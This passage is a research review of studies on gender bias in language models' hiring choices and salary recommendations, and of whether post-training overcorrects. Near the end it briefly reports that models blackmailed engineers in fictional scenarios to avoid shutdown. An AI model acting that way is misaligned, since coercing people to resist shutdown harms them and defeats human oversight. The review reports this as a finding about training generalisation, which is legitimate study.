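| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.6 | 18 |

Ministral was responding to the order of the candidates. It recommended the woman for 1.4 percent of adverts in one order and for almost all of them in the other, so its average shows hardly any preference for either gender. The evidence of a preference for men comes from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which favoured them in both orders.

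Llama 3.1 also followed occupational stereotypes. It recommended the woman for 31 percent of jobs in construction and extraction but 50 percent of jobs in personal care and service. About 2 percent of the adverts specified a man or a woman, and the models usually chose accordingly, but the stereotyped pattern remained when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi left those adverts out.

### Why the results differ

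The size and age of the models can't explain the disagreement, because the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the man for most of the Indian adverts but accepted women slightly more often in Gao and colleagues' test. Rozado also found no link between a model's size and its preference for women.

The missing CVs are a more promising explanation. When a model sees only a job advert and two titles, the type of work is almost the only thing that could favour one candidate, so a stereotype about who does that work can decide the answer. A CV gives the model other evidence. But Gao and colleagues' test also differs from the Indian experiment in the country, the gender cue and the number of candidates the model sees at once. A researcher could test which of these differences matter by adding CVs to the Indian adverts, then changing the other features one at a time.

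Most models favoured women both when they chose between two candidates (Rozado; Bone and colleagues) and when they judged each candidate separately, through scores (An and colleagues) or yes-or-no decisions (Gao and colleagues). Asking for a choice instead of a separate judgement therefore seems to affect the size of the gap more than its direction. The effect of the country is harder to assess, though the Japanese result suggests that the preference for women is not limited to American résumés.

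The results may also depend on which occupations a study covers. *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a study published in *PNAS* in November 2026 that used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, then examined how models screened them. The average gender gap in screening was close to zero because women were disadvantaged in some male-dominated occupations and favoured in some female-dominated ones. Where women made up less than 10 percent of the workforce, a woman's chance of passing the first screen was 4.8 percentage points lower.

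Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, gave that figure in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) and argued that such offsetting gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. They may partly explain it. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, tested applications for teaching jobs, most of which are held by women. In Rozado's experiment, too, the models chose women more often in professions with a larger share of women (correlation 0.48).

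But offsetting gaps can't explain all the disagreement. Models favoured women in every profession Rozado tested, including the male-dominated ones, and An and colleagues also found higher scores for women in both male- and female-dominated jobs. In those two studies, the occupation could at most have changed the size of women's advantage.

### Lower-wage jobs and lower pay for the same job

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also compared the wages in the adverts where employers had stated them. Most models recommended women for lower-paid jobs. This is a different kind of inequality from the double-standard pattern, in which the models themselves set lower pay for women.

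Suppose one advert offers a receptionist 200,000 rupees a year and another offers a network engineer 400,000. If a model recommends Ms. X for the receptionist's job and Mr. X for the engineer's, the women it recommends will earn less on average, even though neither employer would pay a woman less than a man for the same work. Economists call this sorting. In a matched-résumé test of pay, the job stays the same and the model itself suggests a lower salary for Emily than for Jacob. Setting one salary for each job would remove the gap between Emily and Jacob but would not change the sorting.

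Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared the models on equal terms by adjusting each model's cut-off so that it recommended women for half the adverts. The jobs for which it recommended women then paid less than those for which it recommended men in five of the models: about 9 percent less for Granite and Llama 3.1, 13 percent less for Qwen2.5, 48 percent less for Gemma and 57 percent less for Ministral. For Llama 3, they paid about 16 percent more.

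Without the adjustment, Gemma recommended women for 87 percent of the adverts. A model can therefore favour women in most of its choices and still rank them highest for the worst-paid jobs. An employer who checked only how often the model chose women would miss this.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined Llama 3.1's original recommendations in more detail. The jobs for which it chose women paid about 3 percent less overall. The gap reversed when they compared adverts within the same occupation and state, and disappeared when they also allowed for differences such as experience and full-time hours. The model's choices lowered women's average wages by steering them towards different occupations. It could not offer a woman less for the same job, because the employers had already set the wages.

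## Do other studies find that models suggest lower pay for women?

When a model has to choose a salary itself, most studies find that it chooses a lower one for women. The gap is usually about 1 to 3 percent, close to the gap of under 3 cents on the dollar that Gerszberg and colleagues found. But in some studies the model suggests what an employer should offer, while in others it estimates what a candidate probably earns or suggests what they should ask for. The best evidence on current models is about what a candidate should ask for, which is the question furthest from an employer's decision.

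### Advice to a candidate

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), the Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 answers, examined the advice language models give on negotiating a job. Its two experiments signalled gender in different ways.

The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests modelled on what real managers had typed into a negotiation coach. The candidate was identified as a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, and working as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. On average, the advice was to seek $2,408 more if the candidate was a man, and the figure was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

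In the second experiment, Born and colleagues signalled gender with first names and matching pronouns, and sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. All four models recommended significantly higher salaries for men, by $5,820 on average.

The average gap depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it doesn't show that names have more than twice the effect of an explicit statement. Claude's gap was $15,915, while the smallest, from Llama 3.3 70B, was $1,594. Since every model answered the same number of requests, the three models other than Claude must average about $2,500, almost the same as in the first experiment. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap than on the average.

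The models also gave men more room to negotiate. The salary range in each answer was, on average, $2,961 wider for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested a range spanning $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Some of the extra width may follow from the higher salaries suggested for men, because 15 percent either side of a larger figure covers more dollars.

The researchers also used the answers from the first experiment to compile a list of 25 things a candidate can negotiate, such as stock options, parental leave and help with relocation. In the second experiment, the models ranked all 25 by priority. They ranked ten significantly higher for women and fourteen significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Remote work and parental leave showed the largest differences, with the odds of a higher ranking more than twice as great for women. The items ranked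 higher for men included stock options, relocation, severance pay and salary increases.

To find out whether these differences followed a stereotype, Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women. The rank correlation between the ratings and this difference in priority was −0.71, where −1 would mean that the two measures put the terms in exactly opposite orders. The estimate is rough because there were only 25 terms (95 percent confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45).

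The rankings could help explain the salaries. If a model assumes that a woman is likely to want flexible hours, it may suggest a lower salary in exchange. The prompts contained nothing about children or a preference for flexibility, so the model would have to make that assumption itself. Born and colleagues did not test this link, but a study could do so by stating in the prompt that the candidate has no interest in flexible work and checking whether the salary gap shrinks.

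All of this advice is for candidates, so it is not evidence that a model acting for an employer would offer a woman less. A salary target combines an estimate of what the job pays with a judgement about how hard to negotiate. A model could value a woman's work as highly as a man's and still give her a lower target, perhaps because its training text describes employers reacting badly to women who ask for more. A woman who followed the advice might still end up with lower pay, but Born and colleagues did not study how people use it.

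### The same negotiation from the employer's side

In an older study, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of ChatGPT released between June 2023 and May 2024. They sent each version 98,800 prompts about a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a programme manager. Half the prompts were written as if by the graduate and half as if by the hiring manager, and all asked for an opening offer.

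When the graduate was asking, all four versions suggested about $1,000, or 1 percent, more for "he/him" than for "she/her". A Harvard degree, by comparison, added about $7,100. When the manager was asking, the results were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo suggested $132 more for men, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o suggested $551 more for women, although this missed the researchers' very strict threshold for significance.

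A gap in advice therefore doesn't guarantee a gap in offers. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), which Keita and colleagues cite, also found bias most pronounced in salary negotiation advice. But Geiger and colleagues changed both the speaker and the gender cue. The graduate listed pronouns in a separate sentence, while the manager used "he" or "she" in passing. The subtler cue may have had less effect regardless of who was asking.

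*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) did find lower salary offers for women when models acted as hiring managers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B to recommend salaries for people in 28 occupations. They took 560 real biographies, removed the names and gendered pronouns, and presented each one under 320 first names. In almost every occupation with a significant gap, the models offered less to candidates with women's names, by up to 1.8 percent. The exceptions were the occupations of rapper for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and DJ and model for Llama 3.

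Nghiem and colleagues also asked for salaries with no biography, only a name and an occupation. The gaps were larger with a biography than without one, although the researchers had expected a biography to reduce them by giving the model better information. Across the 16 occupations that they later compared with official statistics, adding a biography raised the average size of the gap from 0.14 to 0.40 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.42 to 1.01 percent for Llama 3.

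That result is surprising because the lack of CVs seemed a likely reason for the stereotyped choices with the Indian job adverts. It is also harder now to attribute the salary gaps in Born and colleagues' first experiment to its prompts, which deliberately included little about the candidate, since more detail might not have reduced them.

### What recruiters' estimates depend on

Keita and colleagues' experiment is much larger and more recent, though its models are old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a woman and one for a man in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Each model read them in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior human-resources expert with fairness training.

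In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions. The gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Estimates were higher for men in every racial group, and the result held across 48 ways of analysing the data. The expert's fairness training made little difference to estimates based on the whole profile. Only GPT-3.5's gap changed significantly, shrinking by $321.

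The prompt tells the model to "predict" the candidate's salary rather than recommend one. Women earn less than men on average, so a lower prediction for a woman might be a reasonable guess about the market and still be unfair as an offer. But the models Nghiem and colleagues tested also suggested lower salaries for women when the prompt asked for a recommendation, so the word "predict" is unlikely to be the whole reason for the gap.

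A bigger complication is that the candidates' descriptions differ along with their gender. In one pair of versions, Mrs. Nancy Wright (she/her) is a "sympathetic" professional whose colleagues call her caring and supportive, while Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him) is a "strong" professional. If the model estimates a higher salary for Daniel Hill, it could be responding to his gender or to the word "strong".

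Keita and colleagues separated these influences in a follow-up with 300 of the résumés and four of the models. They varied the identity header (name, honorific and pronouns) independently of the gendered descriptions. Besides the two original versions of each résumé, they made two with the descriptions swapped, so that Nancy Wright was also described as "strong" and Daniel Hill as "sympathetic".

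Write $S$ for the average salary estimate, with the header first and the descriptors second, so that $S_{FM}$ is the estimate for a female header with male-coded descriptors. The effect of the header is the average difference it makes when the descriptors stay the same:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{MF} - S_{FF}) + (S_{MM} - S_{FM})\big]$$

The effect of the descriptors is the average difference they make when the header stays the same:

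$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{FM} - S_{FF}) + (S_{MM} - S_{MF})\big]$$

The two add up to $S_{MM} - S_{FF}$, the full gap between the original male and female versions. In an invented example, the original female version gets $80,000 and the original male version gets $82,500. If the female header with male-coded descriptors gets $81,500, and the male header with female-coded descriptors gets $81,000, the header accounts for $1,000 of the $2,500 gap and the descriptors account for $1,500.

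The results below are percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions. A positive number means the estimate was higher for the male header or the male-coded descriptors.

| Model | Role | Header | Descriptors | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
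| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45 (not significant) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47 (not significant) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The descriptors raised the estimate in all eight rows, but the header had a significant effect in only four. Averaged equally across the rows, the descriptors add 1.8 percent and the header 0.8 percent, so the descriptors account for about 70 percent of the gap. GPT-4o-mini showed no sign of favouring men because of the header, so the $899 a year it added for the male versions in the main experiment may be due entirely to how the résumés described the candidates.

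The descriptors matter so much partly because some of them indicate seniority. The male versions could include "board committee chair" or "senior manager", and the female versions "team lead" or "people manager". An employer would reasonably expect a board committee chair to earn more than a team lead. But seniority can't explain the whole gap, because the male versions still had higher average estimates in all ten combinations when both versions said "business leader", although the difference was statistically clear in only six.

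The remaining effect comes from the personality words, and it is debatable whether a higher estimate for a "decisive" candidate is a gender bias. Women generally gained about as much as men when their résumés included the male-coded descriptors. The words would create a gender gap only if real applications described women as warm and men as decisive. Keita and colleagues chose these words because earlier research had found that pattern in letters of recommendation.

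### Telling the model to look at the name

In their main experiment, Keita and colleagues also asked the model for each salary estimate under different instructions. One told it to use the entire profile, and another told it to use only the name. The model received the full résumé in both cases.

Compared with using the entire profile, the name-only instruction widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, by $768 to $2,784. In the ordinary recruiter role, the gap grew from $2,088 to $4,846 for Mistral and from $1,924 to $3,486 for DeepSeek. Llama's gap did not widen in either role, and in the recruiter role it fell from $2,082 to $1,009.

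Telling a model to use only the name is close to telling it to guess from gender and ethnicity, because a name contains little else relevant to pay. Keita and colleagues therefore treat this instruction as a stress test, and few recruiters would write such a prompt. Still, the result suggests that most of these models associate men's names with higher salaries, and that the rest of the résumé usually weakens the association. However, the gendered descriptors were still in the text and the models may not have ignored them as told, so names alone may not explain the result.

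### Salaries for invented workers

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the main study to find almost no pay gap. The researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations. They gave the models an occupation and asked for a profile of someone who does that job in the United States, including a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography.

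Official statistics for these occupations show men earning more, with a median gap of $7,592. In the invented profiles, the median gap was zero for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral. For Gemini, the paper gives two figures, $750 in the text and zero in a chart caption. For example, male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but all the models except Gemini gave them the same salary.

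Inventing a worker is a different task from recommending pay for a candidate. When a model invents Emily Carter the accountant, it chooses her gender, age and salary itself. It isn't asked what she deserves or what an employer should pay her, and it can give her a typical accountant's salary. Because gender isn't randomly assigned, the women a model invents may also differ from the men in age or other respects, which makes their salaries harder to compare.

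The models' choices of gender also limited the comparison. DeepSeek and Mistral typically made every worker in an occupation the same gender, so women's and men's pay in that occupation could not be compared. Official earnings for both women and men were available for only 25 of the occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues excluded any of these in which a model had invented workers of only one gender, leaving between 11 and 24 occupations, depending on the model.

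A median can also hide a small gap. Models often suggest round numbers, so if 60 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men in an occupation get exactly $95,000, both medians are $95,000 whatever the others get. Nghiem and colleagues compared averages because their models' median salaries were almost identical for women and men. Geiger and colleagues found many significant differences between pronouns even where the medians were equal. The medians could also have hidden a 1 percent gap in the invented salaries.

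Still, a gap close to the real one of $7,592 should have shown up. These models evidently don't give women much lower salaries every time they write a profile that includes both gender and salary. The lower figures in the other studies came from prompts that asked the model to judge a particular candidate or give advice.

### Hiring, ratings and pay for the same candidates

A study can confirm the double standard only by showing that the same models that suggest lower salaries for women also prefer them as candidates. Of the studies in this section, only Nghiem and colleagues' includes a hiring decision, and none includes a qualification rating. Keita and colleagues collected job suggestions and short written recommendations, but did not ask the models whether to hire anyone.

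In Nghiem and colleagues' hiring test, the models chose one name from a list of eight, with a woman and a man from each of four racial groups. GPT-3.5 chose White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. But when the same models suggested salaries for people described in biographies, GPT-3.5 suggested significantly less for White women than for White men in 19 of 28 occupations, and significantly more in none of them. Llama 3 suggested less for White women in 16 occupations and more in three.

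This closely resembles the double standard, at least for White women, but the hiring test used only names, while the salaries were for people with full biographies. The salary test without biographies is a closer match, and its results differ between the two models. Llama 3 offered women less in 11 of the 12 occupations with a significant gap. GPT-3.5 had a significant gap in only four occupations and offered women more in three of them.

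The same study found a mismatch between selection and pay for Black men. They were GPT-3.5's most frequent choice for only one of 40 jobs, yet it offered them higher pay than White men in 16 occupations and lower pay in one. An explanation of the double standard that applied only to women would not account for this result.

Gerszberg and colleagues' study appears to be the only one so far to cover hiring, qualifications and pay using the same résumés. Looking for the pattern in newer models means combining results from separate studies. All four models in Born and colleagues' second experiment recommended lower salaries for women. In the hiring and scoring tests described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured women, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant preference.

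Two of the four models therefore both rate women as more qualified and suggest lower pay for them, while the other two show only the lower pay. But the studies used different candidates, and the models were advising candidates on salary, not telling employers what to offer. A direct test would give all four models the same résumés and ask, in separate queries, whether to hire each candidate, how qualified they are and what salary to offer.

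## First explanation: training against discrimination overcorrects

When Gerszberg and colleagues suggested that models might be overcompensating for a risk of bias, they were trying to explain why the models favoured women in hiring. The same idea could also account for the lower pay, provided that whatever causes the overcompensation doesn't reach questions about salary. The full argument has four premises:

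1. Post-training teaches a model not to disadvantage women.
2. A question about whether to hire a woman brings that lesson into play.
3. The lesson overshoots, so the model prefers her to an identical man.
4. A question about her salary brings the lesson into play weakly or not at all, so the answer still reflects an association between women and lower pay from pre-training.

Most of the evidence is about hiring. It shows fairly clearly that post-training strengthens the preference for women, but less clearly that this happens because models are taught not to discriminate. There is very little evidence on whether post-training affects pay in the same way.

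### An accident or a policy?

Gerszberg and colleagues also compared the preference to affirmative action, where an employer decides whom to favour, in which jobs and by how much, usually because few women do the work. Overcorrection is instead an accident in which developers try to train a model to ignore gender and end up with one that prefers women.

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this overcorrection "overdebiasing". The researchers made three versions of each of 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, one with the line "Gender: Female", one with "Gender: Male" and one with neither. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé by score. The male versions ranked significantly lower in at least one industry for seven models, and in all three industries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The raw scores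 showed no significant gap for any model, so the preference was probably consistent but small.

Men did worst in healthcare, where women make up 65 percent of workers worldwide. A policy of helping women into male-dominated work would instead have hurt men more in construction, where women make up 22 percent. "Overdebiasing" was also a guess, because Wang, Wu and colleagues tested only finished models and could not tell whether post-training had caused the preference.

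### The same models before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), two of whom had worked on *JobFair*, made the missing comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 20 post-trained and 9 pre-trained models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 fictitious candidates from official data on the education, experience and skills the job requires. They turned these into résumés with help from GPT-4o and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status near the top. A model then read the job requirements and two résumés in random order and picked one candidate. Each model made 70,800 choices.

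The two candidates always had different qualifications, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature counted towards the choice. For a woman and a man who matched in everything else, the estimate for the post-trained models was

$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose the woman})}{P(\text{choose the man})} = 0.119$$

Undoing the logarithm gives $e^{0.119} \approx 1.13$, so the models chose the woman 13 percent more often than the man. They had to choose one of the two, so they chose the woman about 53 percent of the time. All 20 post-trained models favoured women, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

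The figure can't be compared directly with the 14.46 percent that Gerszberg and colleagues reported, though the two look close, because their models judged candidates one at a time. The women's share of about 53 percent is lower than the 57 percent in Rozado's experiment with pairs of CVs. In the post-trained models, being a woman counted about as much as an extra year of education but less than three extra months of work experience.

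Ten of the post-trained models had a pre-trained counterpart, and comparing the two versions isolates the effect of post-training. The log ratio was 0.0255 for the pre-trained versions, and post-training added 0.1008, an increase of 396 percent. That percentage is large mainly because the starting value was small. For an evenly matched pair, the model's chance of choosing the woman rose from about 50.6 to 53.2 percent.

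Wang, Shen and Thaler also checked whether the increase depended on how many women already work in an occupation, and found no detectable relationship. This is a second reason to doubt that the preference works like a policy for male-dominated jobs.

### A stronger preference or a more decisive model?

The comparison doesn't show why the preference grew. The pre-trained models' choices had almost nothing to do with the candidates' qualifications. Post-training made the models much more responsive to everything on the résumé, which could have increased a slight preference for women even if the training taught them nothing about discrimination.

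The table shows each feature's weight in the matched models before and after post-training. The weights are in the same logarithmic units used earlier, and the last column is the weight after post-training divided by the weight before it.

| Feature of the candidate | Pre-trained | Post-trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black instead of white | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
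| Disabled instead of non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| General skills, one standard deviation higher | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Grades, one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Post-training increased the weight of gender slightly more than that of any qualification. Being a woman was worth a little over three months of work experience before post-training and almost four months afterwards. However, the data for the pre-trained models are consistent with anything from about two to four and a half months, so post-training may not have raised the importance of gender relative to experience at all.

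This distinction matters for the overcorrection argument, though it might not matter to an employer, since the finished model favours women either way. If post-training only made the models more decisive, the preference for women came from pre-training rather than from fairness training that went too far.

The figures for disability are some evidence that post-training did more than enlarge every weight by the same factor. If the penalty for disabled candidates had grown about fourfold, as most of the weights on qualifications did, it would have reached about −0.14. It reached only −0.087, so something in post-training may have limited its growth. A general rule against disadvantaging protected groups could have done this and also given women and Black candidates a slight extra advantage. These differences are small compared with their margins of error, so they are only weak evidence.

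The pre-trained models already slightly favored women, as human employers do in callback experiments. If post-training did teach the models about fairness in hiring, it strengthened this existing preference, which makes "overcorrection" an awkward term for the effect.

### Traces in the training data and inside the model

Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for such a lesson directly in the training data of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the data it trains them on. They examined the safety portion of the example answers used in post-training, which contains 110,295 conversations. They used language models to sort the conversations by topic and checked samples by hand. Gender came up in 5.8 percent of the conversations, race in 5.1 percent and disability in 4.6 percent.

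The groups differed more in how often the conversations supported their equality. There was 34 percent less of this material about disability than about gender, and 40 percent less than about race. So the developers gave the model material in favour of women's equality, as the argument requires. But the conversations come from collections designed mainly to teach models how to handle harmful or inappropriate requests, and supporting equality in a conversation is quite different from preferring a woman in a hiring decision.

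Wang, Shen and Thaler then looked at what happens inside Olmo 3 when a candidate's gender changes. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each turning it into a new set of numbers. They gave the model two prompts that were identical except that the first candidate's label changed from male to female. At each layer, they measured how far this change pushed the numbers towards the answer "1", meaning the first candidate, and away from "2". They then subtracted the pre-trained model's result from the post-trained model's to find what post-training added.

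In the 32-billion-parameter version, post-training had almost no effect in the early layers, but in later layers it increasingly made the label "female" count in the candidate's favor. Across all layers, the shift averaged 0.184 for race, 0.094 for gender and 0.049 for disability. The amount of material on equality follows the same ranking, with the most on race and the least on disability.

With only three groups, though, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six by chance. The measurement inside the model is also only partly independent of the hiring results. The last layers lead almost directly to the answer, so finding a shift towards women there is nearly the same as finding that the model chooses women more often. A better test, which Wang, Shen and Thaler did not run, would be to remove the conversations about gender equality, repeat the post-training and see whether the preference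 shrinks.

### Fairness or inferred ability?

A model might also favour women because it predicts that they are better candidates. If it learned from its training text that women have to do more than men to reach the same position, it would treat the same résumé as stronger evidence of ability for Emily Carter than for Jacob. It would then choose her without applying any norm of fairness.

The way the models treated qualifications offers some support for this. In the post-trained models, a one-standard-deviation increase in general skills raised a man's log odds of being chosen by 0.19 and a woman's by 0.32. Wang, Shen and Thaler compare this credential premium to a known pattern among human employers, who sometimes infer greater ability from the same credentials when a candidate belongs to a disadvantaged group. The pre-trained models already gave a woman's skills almost twice as much weight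 as a man's, although they gave little weight to either.

The preference for women shrank from about 15 percent for candidates with work experience to about 10 percent for those without. The simplest version of the objection, that models just assume women are more able, does not easily explain this drop. Résumés without work experience also left out the candidate's general skills, which appeared only in the descriptions of past jobs. If models made that assumption, they should have relied on it more when they had less information about the candidate, and the preference should have grown.

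A more careful version of this explanation may still hold. A model could predict weaker qualifications for women when it has little information about them, then give them extra credit when their credentials turn out to be good. That would explain both the premium and the smaller preference when experience is missing. Wang, Shen and Thaler compare this behaviour to statistical discrimination, in which employers use group membership to guess what they can't observe. They leave open whether the models' predictions are accurate.

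*JobFair* found evidence against this kind of guessing. It cut the résumés to roughly 10, 40 or 60 percent of their content. If the models had been using gender to fill in missing information, the gap between women and men should have changed as the résumés got shorter. The gap didn't change significantly for eight of the ten models. Claude 3 Sonnet favoured women more when it had less information, and Llama 3 8B favoured them less. But *JobFair* used a very strict threshold for significance, so it could have missed moderate changes in the other eight.

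The preference for women could come from fairness, inferred ability, or both, and a model could have learned both from the same texts about the obstacles women face. But inferred ability is less useful for explaining the double standard, because a model that rates Emily as more able than Jacob should favor her in both hiring and pay. Explaining her lower salary would require a further assumption about pay, as it does in the overcorrection argument.

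### A shift towards women on top of old stereotypes

The overcorrection argument also requires older associations to survive post-training and reappear when someone asks about pay. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found something similar in stories about workers. The study used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which is available in its pre-trained form and after each of three stages of post-training. In these stages, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises tasks whose answers a computer can check.

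The researchers asked models for a short story about the life of a worker in one of 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. They collected 9,600 stories and used another model to identify the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training as in the pre-trained model, 2.77 times as high after the next stage and 3.14 times as high after the last. If the pre-trained model had written about women in half its stories, the share would have risen to about 70, 73 and 76 percent after the three stages.

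Only the first increase is clear, because the margins of error for the three stages overlap heavily. Even that increase might partly reflect the prompts, because the pre-trained model continued an existing story, while the others wrote one from an instruction.

The stereotypes persisted despite this shift towards women. Across all four versions of the model, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Male-dominated occupations were still the least likely to get a woman after post-training.

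Gadhia and colleagues also looked for a simple cause in the example answers. Words for women appeared 7.7 percent more often than words for men, too small a difference to explain the shift. Where the examples mentioned an occupation, they more often associated it with men. The pre-trained model already overrepresented women, relative to the American workforce, in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered. As with the hiring choices, post-training seems to have increased an existing tendency.

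A separate set of stories is closer to a matched-résumé test, because the prompt stated the worker's gender. Post-training made these stories less positive in tone for both genders, but the drop after the first stage was smaller for women (0.89 standard deviations) than for men (1.35). This relative gain for women fits their higher qualification ratings, although the tone of a story about a worker is a very different measure from a rating of her résumé.

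Other studies differ on how much stereotyping remains after post-training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared pre-trained and post-trained models on prompts that combined an occupation with a demographic group. Post-training generally raised the expertise scores but left the groups in much the same order. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), a study of job recommendations, found considerably less gender bias in post-trained models than in pre-trained ones. However, the pre-trained models produced only about a tenth as many recommendations, and small samples can make two groups look more different than they are.

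If both layers exist, they can produce the double standard by simple addition. Write the gap between women and men on a question $q$ as

$$G_q = a_q + c_q$$

where $a_q$ is the association from pre-training, $c_q$ is the push from post-training, and a positive $G_q$ favours women. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that $a$ is −1 for both hiring and pay, and that post-training adds 3 for hiring but only 0.5 for pay. The result is +2 for hiring and −0.5 for pay, so the model favours Emily as a candidate and suggests a lower salary for her. Post-training doesn't have to miss pay altogether. It only has to push too weakly to cancel the older association.

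The invented numbers make the argument look stronger in one respect. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment, the pre-trained models slightly favoured women when choosing candidates, so the real $a$ for hiring would be a little above zero. The two-layer account is consistent with this, but then depends even more on a negative association for pay, which nobody seems to have measured in a pre-trained model with matched résumés.

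### Does pay escape the correction?

No published study appears to have compared the salaries that pre-trained and post-trained versions of the same model recommend for a candidate. Wang, Shen and Thaler studied only selection, and Gadhia and colleagues studied only stories. The studies that found lower salaries for women, including those by Gerszberg, Keita and colleagues, and Born and colleagues, tested only post-trained models.

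Their results are therefore compatible with several accounts of how the pay gap arose. The pre-trained model might have had the same gap, which post-training left unchanged, or a larger one, which post-training reduced. Either would fit the overcorrection argument. But post-training might also have created the gap, for example by making a model that only weakly reflected market salaries reproduce them much more closely. In that case the argument would be wrong about where the lower pay comes from.

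Training against discrimination might plausibly affect how a model chooses between a woman and a man but not the salaries it recommends, because the choice resembles a textbook case of possible discrimination, while a salary request resembles a factual question about the market. Yet equal pay for equal work is one of the best-known principles of fairness between women and men, so a model trained not to disadvantage women might be expected to apply it, especially when the prompt draws attention to fairness. But the pay gap persisted when Keita and colleagues gave their models the role of an expert with fairness training.

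Some general findings about training make it more believable that a model would apply a lesson about discrimination in some contexts but not others. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, says that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey adds that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

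In one example, models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios stopped the behaviour in the test but did not make the models behave better in separate audits, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, a research round-up on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before post-training. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests.

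This work shows that training can succeed in one setting and fail in another, but none of it concerns gender or pay, so it doesn't show that fairness training works for hiring and fails for salaries. The round-up also describes more success when developers teach a model the reasons for good behaviour, so how well training carries over to new settings may depend on how they teach it.

The hiring results create a difficulty here, because the preference for women appeared in all 20 post-trained models and across a wide range of occupations. If it came from conversations like those in Olmo 3's safety data, the models applied what they learned from general discussions of equality to choices between accountants but not to the accountants' salaries. That could happen, but poor generalisation doesn't explain why the training would carry over to hiring and not to pay.

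The boundary is even stranger because the preference for women was stronger in better-paid occupations. When an occupation's wage (on a logarithmic scale) rose by one standard deviation, the female advantage increased from about 13 to 15 percent, and the matched pairs showed that post-training had introduced this tendency. Post-trained models therefore favor women even for highly paid jobs. If an old association between women and low pay survives, it must affect the salary a model suggests for a candidate more than the kind of job it selects her for.

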